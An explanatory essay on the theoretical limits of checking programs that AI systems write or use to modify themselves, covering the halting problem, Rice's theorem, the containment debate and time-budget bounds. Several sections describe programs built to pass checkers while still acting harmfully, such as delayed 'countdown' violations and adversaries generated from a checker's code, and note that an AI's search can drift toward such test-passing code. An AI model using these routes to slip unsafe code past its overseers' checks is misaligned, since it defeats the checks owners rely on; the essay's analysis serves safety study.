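# Why the Behaviour of Programs Written by AI Systems Is Hard to Guarantee in Advance

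## What a guarantee about a program's behaviour would say

A behavioural guarantee for a program is a justified claim, made before the program runs, that every run will meet a stated requirement. Such guarantees matter wherever software can cause irreversible damage. They have become a concern of AI safety because AI systems now write programs, and change their own code, without a person specifying each line.

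Suppose an AI system looks after the servers of a small online shop, and the disks are filling up with old log files, the records that software keeps of its own activity. The system writes a short routine to run every night. The routine deletes each log in the folder `/var/log/shop` that is more than thirty days old, then adds one line to a summary. The owners' most important requirement is that the routine must never delete anything outside that folder.

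The text of this routine is a *program*, a finite string of symbols that gives a computer exact instructions. Its *behaviour* is what it visibly does when it runs, here the files it deletes and the line it writes. Two versions of the routine may share hardly a line and still delete the same files every night. But a single stray space can change which files are deleted. On a Unix-like system, the command `rm -r /var/log/shop` removes the shop's log folder, while `rm -r /var/log /shop` removes the whole `/var/log` folder, including other programs' logs.

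The owners' rule is the beginning of a *specification*, a precise statement of allowed or required behaviour, but it leaves some cases open. Does emptying a file count as deleting it? If the folder contains a link to a file elsewhere on the disk, does that file count as inside the folder? Does the routine break the rule if it starts a second program that does the deleting? A guarantee covers only the specification as written, so somebody has to settle these questions first.

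A guarantee also has to define what counts as visible. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies an AI assistant that submits small programs for approval. One of the paper's secrecy specifications requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it has received. The specification covers the published values, their order and their number, but not their timing. If the shop's logs contain a password, the routine could produce the same summary whatever the password is, but take an hour longer when the password begins with a vowel. The routine would meet the specification, even though anyone who timed it could learn something about the password.

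### "Never" and "eventually"

The rule about the folder is a *safety property*, a requirement that something never happens. If the routine breaks it, a finite record is enough to show as much: the log of one night, up to the moment when the wrong file disappeared. Pérez-Acle writes a requirement of this kind with a simple test, B(p, t), which is true when program p performs the forbidden operation within its first t steps. The program is safe when the test fails for every t:

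$$p \text{ is safe} \iff \text{for all } t,\ \text{not } B(p,t).$$

The owners presumably also want the disk space back. "The routine eventually finishes and writes its summary" is a *liveness property*, a requirement that something eventually happens. No finite record can show that a program has broken it. If the routine has run for six hours without finishing, it may finish in the seventh. Pérez-Acle's version, which he calls response, covers every input n, where A(p, n, t) is true when p has returned a valid answer to n within t steps:

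$$p \text{ is responsive} \iff \text{for all } n \text{ there is a } t \text{ with } A(p,n,t).$$

This formula contains no deadline and no standard for how good the answer is. Adding a deadline changes the kind of requirement. "The routine finishes within ten minutes" is a safety property, because a record of the first ten minutes shows whether the routine has broken it.

Most useful specifications need both kinds. A program that does nothing never deletes a file outside the folder, so it meets the owners' rule, but it also leaves the disk full. Pérez-Acle finds the same pair in the First Law of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* stories. The law prohibits a robot from injuring a human being and adds a duty to act when inaction would allow one to come to harm.

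### Checkers, sound and complete

A person can read one nightly routine carefully, but for a steady stream of programs the owners would want a *checker*, an automatic procedure that reads or runs a program and then accepts it, rejects it or abstains. A checker is *sound* for a given specification if it never accepts a program that violates the specification, and *complete* if it accepts every program that meets the specification.

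Two crude checkers for the folder rule show that a checker can be sound or complete without being both. Suppose that programs can delete files only through a single delete command, and that the first checker accepts a program only if this command appears nowhere in its text. This checker is sound but far from complete, since it rejects the log-tidying routine and every other program that deletes only what it should. The second checker runs each program for ten minutes on a copy of the disk and accepts it if nothing outside the folder has disappeared. It is complete, because every program that meets the specification passes, but it is not sound, because a routine that clears the customer database on 29 February would pass if tested on any other day.

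If the owners know that a checker is sound, its acceptance of a program guarantees that every run will obey the rule, including runs on leap days and with folders of any size. A checker that abstains on every program is also sound, but it is useless. Completeness determines how many useful programs a checker accepts.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply the same two terms, sound and complete, to updates that an AI system proposes for itself. Their specification compares the current program p with a candidate q, and requires q to score strictly higher than p on some measure J of true performance. A sound checker approves only real improvements, and a complete checker approves all of them. In practice, they note, the checker may be a test suite, a static analyser (a tool that examines code without running it) or a reward model (a trained network that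 scores outputs). Each of these must stop and return a decision. J does not have to meet this condition, and evaluating it perfectly might require unlimited testing.

### Fixed repertoires and open-ended generation

The difficulty of the checker's task depends on where the programs come from. The shop could give its AI system a *fixed repertoire* of twenty maintenance routines that engineers have written, tested and locked, including one that tidies logs. The system then chooses only which routine to run and when. It can still choose badly, but engineers can examine each routine once, without time pressure, and their findings hold as long as the routine and its surroundings stay the same.

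A repertoire grows quickly if the system may combine the routines in it. Twenty routines in sequences of ten give about ten trillion possibilities, though each consists of routines that somebody has examined. If the system may also add conditions and repetitions ("run this until that folder is empty"), it is in effect writing programs.

*Open-ended code generation* has no such list, and the system may produce any text that the computer will run. With the 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard, there are 95 to the power of 1,000 possible texts of a thousand characters, a number with 1,978 digits. Most are gibberish, but an enormous number are working programs, and because programs have no maximum length, the set of possible programs is unbounded. Engineers cannot examine every possible program in advance, so a guarantee has to come from a method that works on a program nobody has seen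 before.

By late 2026, open-ended generation was ordinary practice at large software companies, though people were still involved in much of it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). At OpenAI, agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, 2026). More than half of the successful longer tasks, those of four to eight hours, needed at least one human intervention (Fortune, 2026).

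One of these figures is a share of code and the others are shares of tasks, and none measures how closely the engineers looked. Review also takes time. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarises a study of more than 700 firms in which coding agents significantly increased how much code developers produced, but not how much software their companies shipped. The site's editor filed the story under "human-review-bottleneck". An engineer who approves a change has usually read its text and seen it pass some tests. That can be good grounds for confidence, but it amounts to a behavioural guarantee only if the engineer's reasons cover every run.

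### Why writing a program and rewriting oneself raise the same question

Any argument about all possible programs needs a definition of "program" that does not depend on one programming language. The usual choice is the *Turing machine*, which the English mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936. It has an endless tape of cells with one symbol in each, a head that sits over one cell, a current state from a finite list, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the state and the symbol under the head determine which rule applies, and the rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The machine runs until a rule halts it. For every program in Python or C, there is a Turing machine that computes the same thing.

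The log-tidying routine makes a very small Turing machine. Let each cell stand for a place on the disk, with R for a recent log, O for an old one and E for the end of the folder. Whatever lies to the right of E belongs to somebody else. One working state and four rules are enough:

| Symbol under the head | Symbol to write | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| R (recent log) | R | move right and continue |
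| O (old log) | blank | move right and continue |
| blank | blank | move right and continue |
| E (end of folder) | E | halt |

When the machine starts at the left end of a tape that reads R O O R E, it blanks the two old logs and halts at its fifth step without touching anything beyond E.

Turing also described a *universal machine*. Its tape holds the coded rule table of another machine, followed by that machine's input, and the universal machine carries out the other machine's steps. An ordinary computer with a Python interpreter is a universal machine, except that its memory is finite. For such a machine, a program is data, a string of symbols like any other, until it runs. The machine runs the string the same way whether a person typed it, an AI system generated it or a running program assembled it.

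For this reason, the nightly routine and a rewrite of the AI system itself can be considered together. The system creates the routine by saving a new text and passing it to the interpreter, and it rewrites itself by replacing the text that the interpreter will read the next time the system starts. Replacing or extending the code that determines a system's own later behaviour is called *self-modification*, and the resulting system is the original's *successor*. In practice the two acts can overlap. If the AI system adds the tidying routine to the tools it will use from now on, it has written a new program and modified itself in one step.

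Moser and colleagues build their account on this equivalence. They treat an agent as a stored file, for example a model checkpoint (the saved numbers that make up a trained neural network) together with the code that runs it. Any such file is a finite string of bits, which can be read as a whole number, so each agent has a number p and each proposed update is another number q. An update could be a code patch, a rewritten prompt, a new checkpoint or a changed policy for using tools. In each case the checker is given a program and a specification, as with the log routine.

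### The halting problem

The tidying machine halts on R O O R E. Without the E, the same four rules make the head run past the end of the folder, blank every old log it meets in other people's folders, and then move right over empty tape for ever. With one symbol missing from the input, the machine violates both the safety property and the liveness property.

This machine halts exactly when there is an E under the head or somewhere to its right, so it is easy to tell in advance which inputs will make it stop. The *halting problem* is the general question of whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. A question is *decidable* if a single procedure always answers it correctly in finite time. The halting problem is undecidable, which means that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program and every input. This result has its roots in Turing's 1936 paper.

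### Programs that contain their own text

Since program text is data, a program can work on program text, and that includes its own. It might seem that a program could not contain a full copy of itself, because the copy would have to contain a further copy, and so on without end. A *quine*, a program that prints exactly its own text without reading it from a file, shows the way round this. Here is one in Python:

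```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program, with a gap at `%r`. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which matches the two lines above character for character. The program does not need to contain an endless series of copies because it uses the template twice, once as the pattern to print and once as the text that fills the gap.

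Printing is only one thing to do with the result. In place of the `print` command a programmer can put any other operation on the finished text, such as counting its characters or sending it to another program. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved the general form of this fact. According to *Kleene's recursion theorem*, for every mechanical procedure f that turns program texts into program texts, there is a program e that behaves exactly as its own transformed version f(e) does:

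$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)}.$$

Here φₑ is the function that program e computes, which has no value for inputs on which e runs for ever. Programs e and f(e) have the same behaviour, though their texts may differ.

We can get a program with access to its own text by choosing an f that turns any text x into a log-tidying routine with x stored as a constant. By the theorem, there is then a text e that behaves like the routine with e stored inside it. This program could pass its own complete text to a checker and receive the verdict before deleting any files.

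## Why no checker can decide every program

A program that can pass its own text to a checker can also react to the verdict, and this is enough to rule out any procedure that decides the halting problem. Suppose somebody has written such a procedure, `halts(p, x)`, which always stops and correctly reports whether program p halts on input x. Anyone could then write this short program:

```python
def contrary(p):
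    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
```

Here `contrary` takes a program text p and uses `halts` to check whether p halts when its input is its own text. If the answer is yes, `contrary` loops for ever, and if the answer is no, it halts. When `contrary` runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever `halts` gives as its output, so no such procedure can be right for every program. The argument does not depend on how `halts` works, so it applies equally to a proof search, a trained neural network and any method not yet invented.

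Turing's own argument was slightly different. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) points out that his paper deals with whether a machine ever prints a particular symbol. If we build a machine so that printing a special symbol stops it, the two questions become the same. The printing version is closer to the online shop's problem, since whether a program ever deletes a file outside the folder is also a question about whether a certain event ever happens.

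If a program halts, anyone can confirm this by running it and waiting. Pérez-Acle calls a set of programs *confirmable* if some procedure eventually accepts every program in the set and never accepts one outside it, though it may run for ever on a program outside the set. The programs that halt are confirmable, but the programs that run for ever are not. If they were, we could test any program by alternating steps of two procedures, one that accepts programs that halt and one that accepts programs that run for ever. One of the two would eventually accept the program, so we could decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

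### From halting to every kind of behaviour

To extend the result to the folder rule, take any program p and any input x, and write a new program T with two steps:

1. Run p on x in a sealed simulation, so that nothing p does reaches the real disk.
2. Delete the customer database.

T breaks the rule exactly when p halts on x. We can write T mechanically, and nobody has to run it. If a checker could decide the folder rule for every program, we could use it on T to find out whether p halts on x. No procedure can determine this for every p and x, so no such checker can exist. An argument that turns each case of one problem into a case of another is called a *reduction*.

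The logician Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result, which he published in 1953. *Rice's theorem* covers every property that depends only on what a program computes, so that two programs computing the same function either both have it or both lack it. If at least one program has the property and at least one lacks it, no procedure can decide which programs have it. The proof in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) follows the same two steps. Suppose that a program which never produces any result lacks the property, and choose some program q that has it. The new program T, given an input y, first simulates p on x and then returns whatever q returns for y:

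$$\varphi_T = \begin{cases} \varphi_q & \text{if } p \text{ halts on } x,\\ \text{undefined everywhere} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

So T has the property exactly when p halts on x. If the program that never produces a result has the property, the same construction works with a q that lacks it.

The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text. A checker can always tell whether the delete command appears in a program, because it only has to read the program to the end. The crude checker that rejects every program containing that command relies on this.

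### The argument about superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the reduction to a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They divide containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) determines whether running program R on input D will harm humans. Control(R, D) blocks the run if it would harm humans and allows it otherwise. Their counterpart of T is HaltHarm, a program that runs a Turing machine on some input and then calls a routine that harms humans. The Turing machine has no contact with the outside world, so HaltHarm harms humans exactly when the machine halts. A procedure that computed Harm for every program and input would therefore decide the halting problem.

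This result concerns all programs, whereas containment concerns one machine. To connect the two, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate a universal Turing machine, that its input D (the state of the world) can include any program, and that it has at least one harmful operation available. Under these assumptions, the difficulty arises even if R stays the same, because D can include HaltHarm and any computation. They conclude that no single algorithm solves every case of the containment problem.

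The proof works for any definition of harm that some programs meet and others do not, so a perfect definition would not help. It also rules out checkers that read a program without running it. Alfonseca and colleagues write that a solution would have to simulate R in isolation, but their proof does not depend on this. They accept that approximate solutions exist, and expect at best a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful.

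### What a checker can confirm

Even if no checker can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, a checker might still be able to confirm every safe program or every unsafe one. Pérez-Acle examines this possibility for checkers that back each verdict with a *certificate*, a finite piece of evidence that a fixed procedure can verify in finite time. If a program deletes a file outside the folder at step 4,012, the number 4,012 is a certificate of the violation, and anyone can verify it by running a copy of the program for that many steps. A set of programs has a complete system of such certificates exactly when it is confirmable, since a checker can try the possible certificates one after another.

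His results differ between three kinds of requirement:

| Requirement | Can a sound checker confirm every violation? | Can a sound checker confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: never delete a file outside the folder | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same report for both secrets | No | No |
| Response: eventually answer every input | No | No |

If a program violates a safety rule, running it will eventually expose the violation. Confirming compliance is harder. Program T obeys the folder rule exactly when p never halts on x, so a checker that confirmed every compliant program would also confirm every case in which a program never halts, which no checker can do.

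Confidentiality requires two constructions. The first program runs p on x in a sealed simulation and then publishes the secret. If p never halts, the program publishes nothing whichever secret it holds, so it complies, and confirming its compliance would again confirm that p never halts. The second program publishes a zero immediately if it holds one secret, but runs p on x before publishing a zero if it holds the other. If p never halts, the report contains a zero for one secret and stays empty for the other, which violates confidentiality. To confirm the violation, a checker would have to establish that the empty report will stay empty for ever.

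Similarly, a program can fail the response requirement by running p on x before it answers anything. For compliance, Pérez-Acle uses a program that, given the number n, simulates p on x for n steps. It loops for ever if p halts within those steps, and otherwise returns zero. If p never halts, the program answers every n. If p halts at step 5,000, the program answers inputs 0 to 4,999 and none after that. A checker cannot distinguish these cases from correct answers alone, however many it collects.

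Each "no" in the table means that no sound checker can eventually confirm every program in the set. A checker can still confirm many individual leaks, for example when one report begins with 0 and the other with 1, and it can confirm that a program with no delete command obeys the folder rule.

### Only what a finite record settles

Pérez-Acle derives all these answers from one criterion. Take a finite record of what a program visibly does, covering finitely many inputs and the first few events on each. A set of programs, defined by their visible behaviour, is confirmable if and only if some mechanical procedure can list a collection 𝓑 of such records with

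$$C = \{\,p : \text{the behaviour of } p \text{ begins with some record in } \mathcal{B}\,\}.$$

Here C is the set in question. If the list exists, a checker can run the program on the inputs in each record and accept as soon as one matches. A set can lack such a list for two reasons.

Sometimes a program can leave the set by taking further actions. A routine that has deleted nothing so far obeys the folder rule, but one more action can break it. To prove that this prevents confirmation, Pérez-Acle builds a program that behaves like a member of the set while secretly running p on x, then behaves like a non-member if p halts. In other cases, membership depends on infinitely many events. A program belongs to the response set if it answers every customer, but a record covers only finitely many.

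A program that runs forever without doing anything visible is a useful test case, because every other program visibly does at least as much. A specification divides programs into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. If both groups contain programs, membership in the silent program's group is not confirmable. The silent program satisfies the folder rule, so compliance with that rule is not confirmable. The same holds for every prohibition that some program violates.

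The criterion is closely related to the *Rice–Shapiro theorem*, a refinement of Rice's theorem. If a property of the functions that programs compute is confirmable, then a function has it exactly when some finite part of the function, a table of finitely many inputs and outputs, already has it. Pérez-Acle extends this from returned values to actions that a program takes along the way, such as deleting a file or publishing a number. He also infers, as a practical rule, that a requirement is easier to certify if a program meets it by visibly doing something. For example, a program meets the requirement "publishes a signed statement before acting" once the statement has appeared in time, and nothing the program does later can undo that.

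### A program whose safety is an open problem

The programs in these proofs contain an arbitrary computation, which may make them look artificial. Pérez-Acle's most concrete example is short and readable. Adapted to the shop, it is:

```python
n = 4
while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n = n + 2
delete_customer_database()
```

The program checks the even numbers from 4 upward until it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, then deletes the database. *Goldbach's conjecture*, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. The program therefore obeys the folder rule exactly when the conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, and Pérez-Acle still listed the conjecture as open in November 2026.

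He ran a version of this program through tests of increasing length, from 10 steps to a million, and it passed them all. The longest run covered every even number up to 2,000,004. For comparison, he wrote a program based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, and that one failed at step 1,001.

A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would certify this particular program at once, even though the general problem is undecidable. This has already happened for a variant whose loop checks only whether n is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats, as 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 does. Every prime qualifies, so this is a weaker requirement than Goldbach's. In 2024 Alexander Mangerel proved that all sufficiently large even numbers meet it, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes. In September 2026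 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved it for every even number above 2 without that assumption, and the proof passed a computer check in the language Lean, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026). This new mathematics made it possible to certify the variant as harmless, although the program's text and behaviour are the same as before.

### The program that acts only if certified

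Any sound checker for the folder rule misses some compliant program, and there is a recipe for writing one down. Let A be the checker, and let q be the following program, which can refer to its own text by Kleene's recursion theorem:

1. Search for a certificate with which A accepts q.
2. If the search finds one, delete the customer database.

If A ever accepted q, then q would find the certificate and delete the database, so A would have accepted an unsafe program. A sound checker cannot do this, so A never accepts q. The search therefore never ends, and q never deletes anything. This means that q obeys the rule, even though A cannot certify that it does.

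Since q consists of A's verification code and a wrapper around it, its length is easy to estimate. If that code has n bits, then

$$|q| = n + O(1),$$

where O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on A. The compliant program that the checker misses is thus longer than the checker by at most a fixed amount, however long the checker is. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple sound checkers with lengths between 64 and 409 characters. The wrapper added between 938 and 949 characters each time. None of the checkers accepted its own q, and none of the four programs performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

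The owners of the shop could add q to a list of approved programs. Their new checker would be longer and still sound, but the recipe would produce a new program that it misses. In *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, Valmari (2013) uses repairs of this kind to show that every imperfect tester for halting has infinitely many hard cases, but no case is hard for all testers. The limit applies to each checker separately. We showed that q is harmless by using the fact that A is sound, which A's certificates do not supply.

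### Does anyone need to check every program?

All these theorems concern worst cases. They rule out a checker that handles every program, but one can fairly object that nobody needs such a checker. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge made this objection a few weeks after the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues appeared. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (CSER, 2021) accepts that no procedure can judge arbitrary programs, but points out that engineers are interested in particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. The reply compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers can also write a program to be easier to verify.

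Everyday practice supports the objection. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) notes that researchers have built many tools for analysing whether programs terminate, despite Turing's result. The paper tests large language models on C programs from a software-verification competition, and a model that predicts a program will run forever must also supply evidence that a machine can check. In the forum discussion *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much from studying AI source*, one participant mentions programming languages such as Coq, where every program that passes the type checker is guaranteed to halt. In the same discussion, a co-author of the CSER reply argues that the pessimistic reading of Rice's theorem would imply that we cannot show any property of any program, which is plainly false.

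Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs and inputs, for example in train scheduling. But they consider such restrictions useless for a superintelligence, whose programs would be in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and whose input would be the state of the world. They argue that problems such as epidemics and climate change do not allow these restrictions. CSER replies that engineers could design an AI system not to execute arbitrary subroutines. It argues that the problems we want the system to solve are not arbitrary, and that the system would surely choose routines likely to finish and to help.

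CSER is right about the mathematics. No theorem prevents engineers from confining a system to a class of programs they can check. Alfonseca and colleagues assert that hard problems rule this out, but they do not prove it. CSER's last point is weaker because it describes what a sensible system would probably run, which is not enough to guarantee its behaviour.

The objection is also much weaker when an AI system writes the programs. An engineer who proves something about a particular program has usually chosen that program, and may have written it with the proof in mind. The shop's checker has to judge whatever the AI system produces, in a language that can express any computation, without knowing the ideas behind it. In 2021 CSER could reasonably doubt that a useful system would execute arbitrary programs. Coding agents now routinely generate and run new programs, and open-ended generation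 does not keep those programs within a checkable class. Owners who want that restriction must impose it themselves and reject every program outside the class, including some that would have been safe and useful.

A small addition can also take a system out of the checkable class. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, recommend building AI systems from components and operations with proven properties, so that every combination is guaranteed to have those properties too. A neural network with a fixed number of layers, for example, always finishes its calculation. But a language model runs such a network repeatedly until it produces a marker that ends the text, and nothing guarantees that it ever will. Developers therefore limit the number of repetitions. If the model is then placed inside an agent that keeps calling it until a task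 is complete, the agent is not guaranteed to finish, even though each call still does.

### How common the hard cases are

If the undecidable cases were extremely rare, a checker that failed only on those might be good enough. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, prove that in one standard model they are. Their Turing machines have n states and a tape that begins at a left edge and extends endlessly to the right. For each combination of state and symbol, a program specifies one of n + 1 next states (including the halt state), one of two symbols and one of two directions, which gives (4(n + 1))²ⁿ programs. They find a set B of programs whose halting a simple procedure can decide, and whose share of all n-state programs approaches 100% as n grows:

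$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{|B\cap P_n|}{|P_n|}=1,$$

where Pₙ is the set of all n-state programs.

The reason is a property of random walks and has little to do with computation. At each step, a random program with a very large number of states, n, nearly always enters a state it has not used before, where it is equally likely to move left or right. The head therefore follows a random walk. Because it starts at the left edge of the tape, it is certain to go over that edge eventually, which ends the computation. Almost every program ends this way before it repeats a state, so a checker only needs to run it for n steps.

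The proof no longer works on a tape that is endless in both directions, because the head cannot fall off. For that model, Hamkins and Miasnikov can offer only a much smaller easy set, the roughly 13.5% of programs that contain no instruction to halt. They call this dependence on the model unsatisfactory. Valmari describes such results as "an anomaly stealing the result", and invents a language called SpaciousC++ to show how easily they arise. A SpaciousC++ program runs as ordinary C++ if the first half of its text consists of spaces, and otherwise halts immediately. Every C++ program has an equivalent in this language, but almost all SpaciousC++ programs are trivial, so a checker could be right about nearly all of them without being able to analyse C++.

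A different choice of language gives the opposite answer. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, consider languages in which the shortest program for any output is at most a constant number of bits longer than in any other language. Padding such as SpaciousC++ requires is impossible there. Let εₙ(A) be the share of programs of at most n bits for which a procedure A gives a wrong answer about halting or none. For every A,

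$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\varepsilon_n(A)>0,$$

so from some length onwards the failure rate never falls below a fixed positive level, which may be different for each A. Allowing A to toss coins does not change this. The theorem does not give the size of that level, and it could be very small.

Pérez-Acle measured failure rates directly for one simple language. He generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, and classed a program as unsafe if it performed a forbidden operation. 1.6% were unsafe. He then tested the programs by running each for a fixed number of steps and passing it if it had done nothing forbidden. A test of 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but wrongly passed 30.2% of those with 24. At that length, 16 steps reduced the share to 2.9% and 32 steps to 0.2%. Across the whole sample, tests of 64 steps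 missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 or more missed none. These figures leave out programs that he could not classify as safe or unsafe.

The confidentiality test, by contrast, wrongly rejected a small share of compliant programs no matter how long it ran, between 0.03% and 0.37% depending on program length. Every one that he examined at 1,024 and 4,096 steps published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds. Whenever the test stopped, one run had published more than the other, and the test treated the difference as a leak.

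The results are encouraging for safety because random programs that do something forbidden tend to do it early. The median first violation came between steps 2 and 6 at every length. Pérez-Acle concludes that the theoretical obstruction arises from adversarial programs rather than typical ones, and cautions that a different distribution of programs would give different rates.

His programs differ from an AI system's code in relevant ways. Their constants went no higher than 7. One of his templates counts down from a number d and performs the forbidden operation at step 2d + 3, so with these constants it always does so by step 17. With d = 63 it does so at step 129, and therefore passes the 128-step test that caught every unsafe program in the sample. For any fixed test length, a large enough d delays the operation until after the test ends. The safety test also ran each program on a single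 input, whereas the shop's routine runs with a different date and a different set of files every night. Failing only on 29 February is an ordinary bug, and running the routine for longer with any other date would not reveal it.

Search makes such cases more common even if nobody intends harm. Suppose an AI system revises its program until the program passes an 8-step test. The test rejects revisions that violate the rule within 8 steps, but not those that first violate it later. In the random sample, 1.6% of programs were unsafe and 30.2% of those passed the test, so about one accepted program in 200 would be unsafe if the system drew its programs at random. The share can be far higher if late violations are correlated with something the search rewards, such as speed or a higher score. An adversary who knows the test can raise the share to 100% by submitting only countdowns.

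## Why time limits and finite memory do not make checking cheap

The theorems so far apply to programs that can run for ever and use unlimited memory. Real computers have a fixed amount of memory, and their owners can stop a program whenever they like. If the shop stops its nightly routine after ten minutes, the owners only need to know whether it deletes a file outside the folder in that time. A checker can find out by running the routine for ten minutes on a copy of the disk.

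This reply to undecidability is correct. A *time budget* is a fixed number of steps, T, after which the owners stop a program or no longer judge it. With the test B(p, t) from earlier, which is true when program p performs the forbidden operation within t steps, the rule becomes

$$p \text{ is safe within } T \iff \text{not } B(p,T).$$

As Pérez-Acle notes, simulating p for T steps decides this question. The same method decides the bounded version of confidentiality with two runs, one for each secret, and the bounded version of response with one run for each input the owners care about.

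The reply works only if the owners fix the machine's size in advance. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* shows why, using a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any program, we can write a logical sentence that describes a complete run ending in a halt, laid out as a grid with one row for each step and one column for each tape cell. Some finite grid fits the sentence exactly when the program halts. A checker that could decide, for every such sentence, whether any finite grid fits it would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. A checker can examine one machine of known size, but no checker can provide, for every program, a single guarantee that covers finite machines of every size.

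### A program that does the opposite

Running a program for T steps takes about T steps. One might hope that a clever checker could read the text and reach the answer sooner. Pérez-Acle's budget theorem rules this out for any checker that always answers and is always right. Let D be such a checker, which receives a program and a budget T and either accepts or rejects. The following program, d, defeats D if D is too fast:

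1. Reconstruct the text of d, by Kleene's method.
2. Run D on that text with budget T, without touching the disk.
3. If D accepts, delete the customer database. If D rejects, stop.

Suppose T is a million and D needs only a thousand steps to check d. If D accepts, d deletes the database soon after step 1,000, well within the budget, so D should have rejected it. If D rejects, d never deletes anything, so D should have accepted it. D can be right only if it takes so long that d is still running D when the budget runs out. Then d has deleted nothing within T steps, and D can correctly accept it.

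In symbols, let t be the number of steps that D takes on d. Then

$$c_D\, g(t+\ell_T) \ge T - c_0.$$

The function g describes how much slower a program runs inside another program, and ℓ is the length of D's input in bits. The two constants c do not depend on T. On an ordinary computer g is linear, so t has to grow in proportion to T.

The program d is also short, because it contains T only as a written number. Ten minutes at a billion steps a second is 600 billion steps, which takes 40 binary digits to write. Doubling T adds one digit to the program and doubles the time the checker needs. So no checker that is always right can keep its running time below a fixed power of the length of its input.

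The proof adapts the *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. It establishes that machines with substantially more time can answer questions that no machine with less time can answer. In a standard modern form,

$$\mathrm{TIME}(f(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{TIME}(h(n)) \quad\text{whenever}\quad f(n)\log f(n) = o(h(n)),$$

where TIME(f(n)) is the set of questions that some machine answers within about f(n) steps on inputs of length n, and h is any ordinary time limit, such as n² or 2ⁿ. To prove it, we build a slower machine that runs each faster machine on the faster machine's own text and gives the opposite answer. If a general shortcut existed for predicting T steps of computation, the faster machines could keep up, and the theorem would be false. Neither result depends on an unproved conjecture.

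A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that runs a program and blocks any attempt at the forbidden operation. Running a program this way takes time proportional to T. A corollary is that, in the worst case, a check made beforehand that is always right can be faster than the sandbox by at most a constant factor. A check that is faster than this on every program must abstain or make a mistake on some of them.

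Useful checkers are still possible. The bound applies to the worst case, not to average running time, and a checker can accept a two-line program with no delete command almost instantly. The sandbox handles only the run that takes place tonight, with tonight's date and files. A check that covers every possible night by running the program would have to repeat that work for each one.

### Eight checkers and the programs built against them

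Pérez-Acle turned the proof into an experiment. He wrote eight checkers and a generator that takes a checker's code and produces the program d for it. He then ran each checker on its own d at eight budgets, doubling from 8 to 1,024 steps.

| How the checker decides | Correct answers on its own adversary |
|---|---|
| Simulates the program for the whole budget | 8 of 8 |
| Simulates it for half the budget | 0 of 8 |
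| Simulates it for the square root of the budget | 0 of 8 |
| Searches the text for the forbidden operation | 0 of 8 |
| Judges by the program's length | 0 of 8 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 of 8 |
| Always accepts | 0 of 8 |
| Always rejects | 0 of 8 |

The successful checker took T + 1 steps each time and was also right on all 40 cases in a separate set he describes as benign. With a budget of 1,024, the half-budget checker answered after 513 steps, and its adversary performed the forbidden operation at step 515. The adversaries were a few hundred characters long whatever the budget.

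The generator had the checkers' code, which an outside attacker might lack. Keeping the code secret makes it harder to write a program that the checkers get wrong, but such a program still exists, so even a faster checker is not right about every program.

### What 64 bits of memory can hold

Finite memory also makes every question about a program's behaviour decidable. A program that uses m bits of memory, including the record of its next instruction, can be in at most 2ᵐ different states. If it runs for 2ᵐ steps without halting, it has visited some state twice and will repeat the same cycle forever. A checker can therefore determine everything the program will ever do by running it for at most 2ᵐ steps.

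At a billion steps a second, visiting every state of a 40-bit memory takes about 18 minutes. A 64-bit memory has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states, and visiting them all takes about 585 years. In many programming languages, a single whole-number variable takes up 64 bits.

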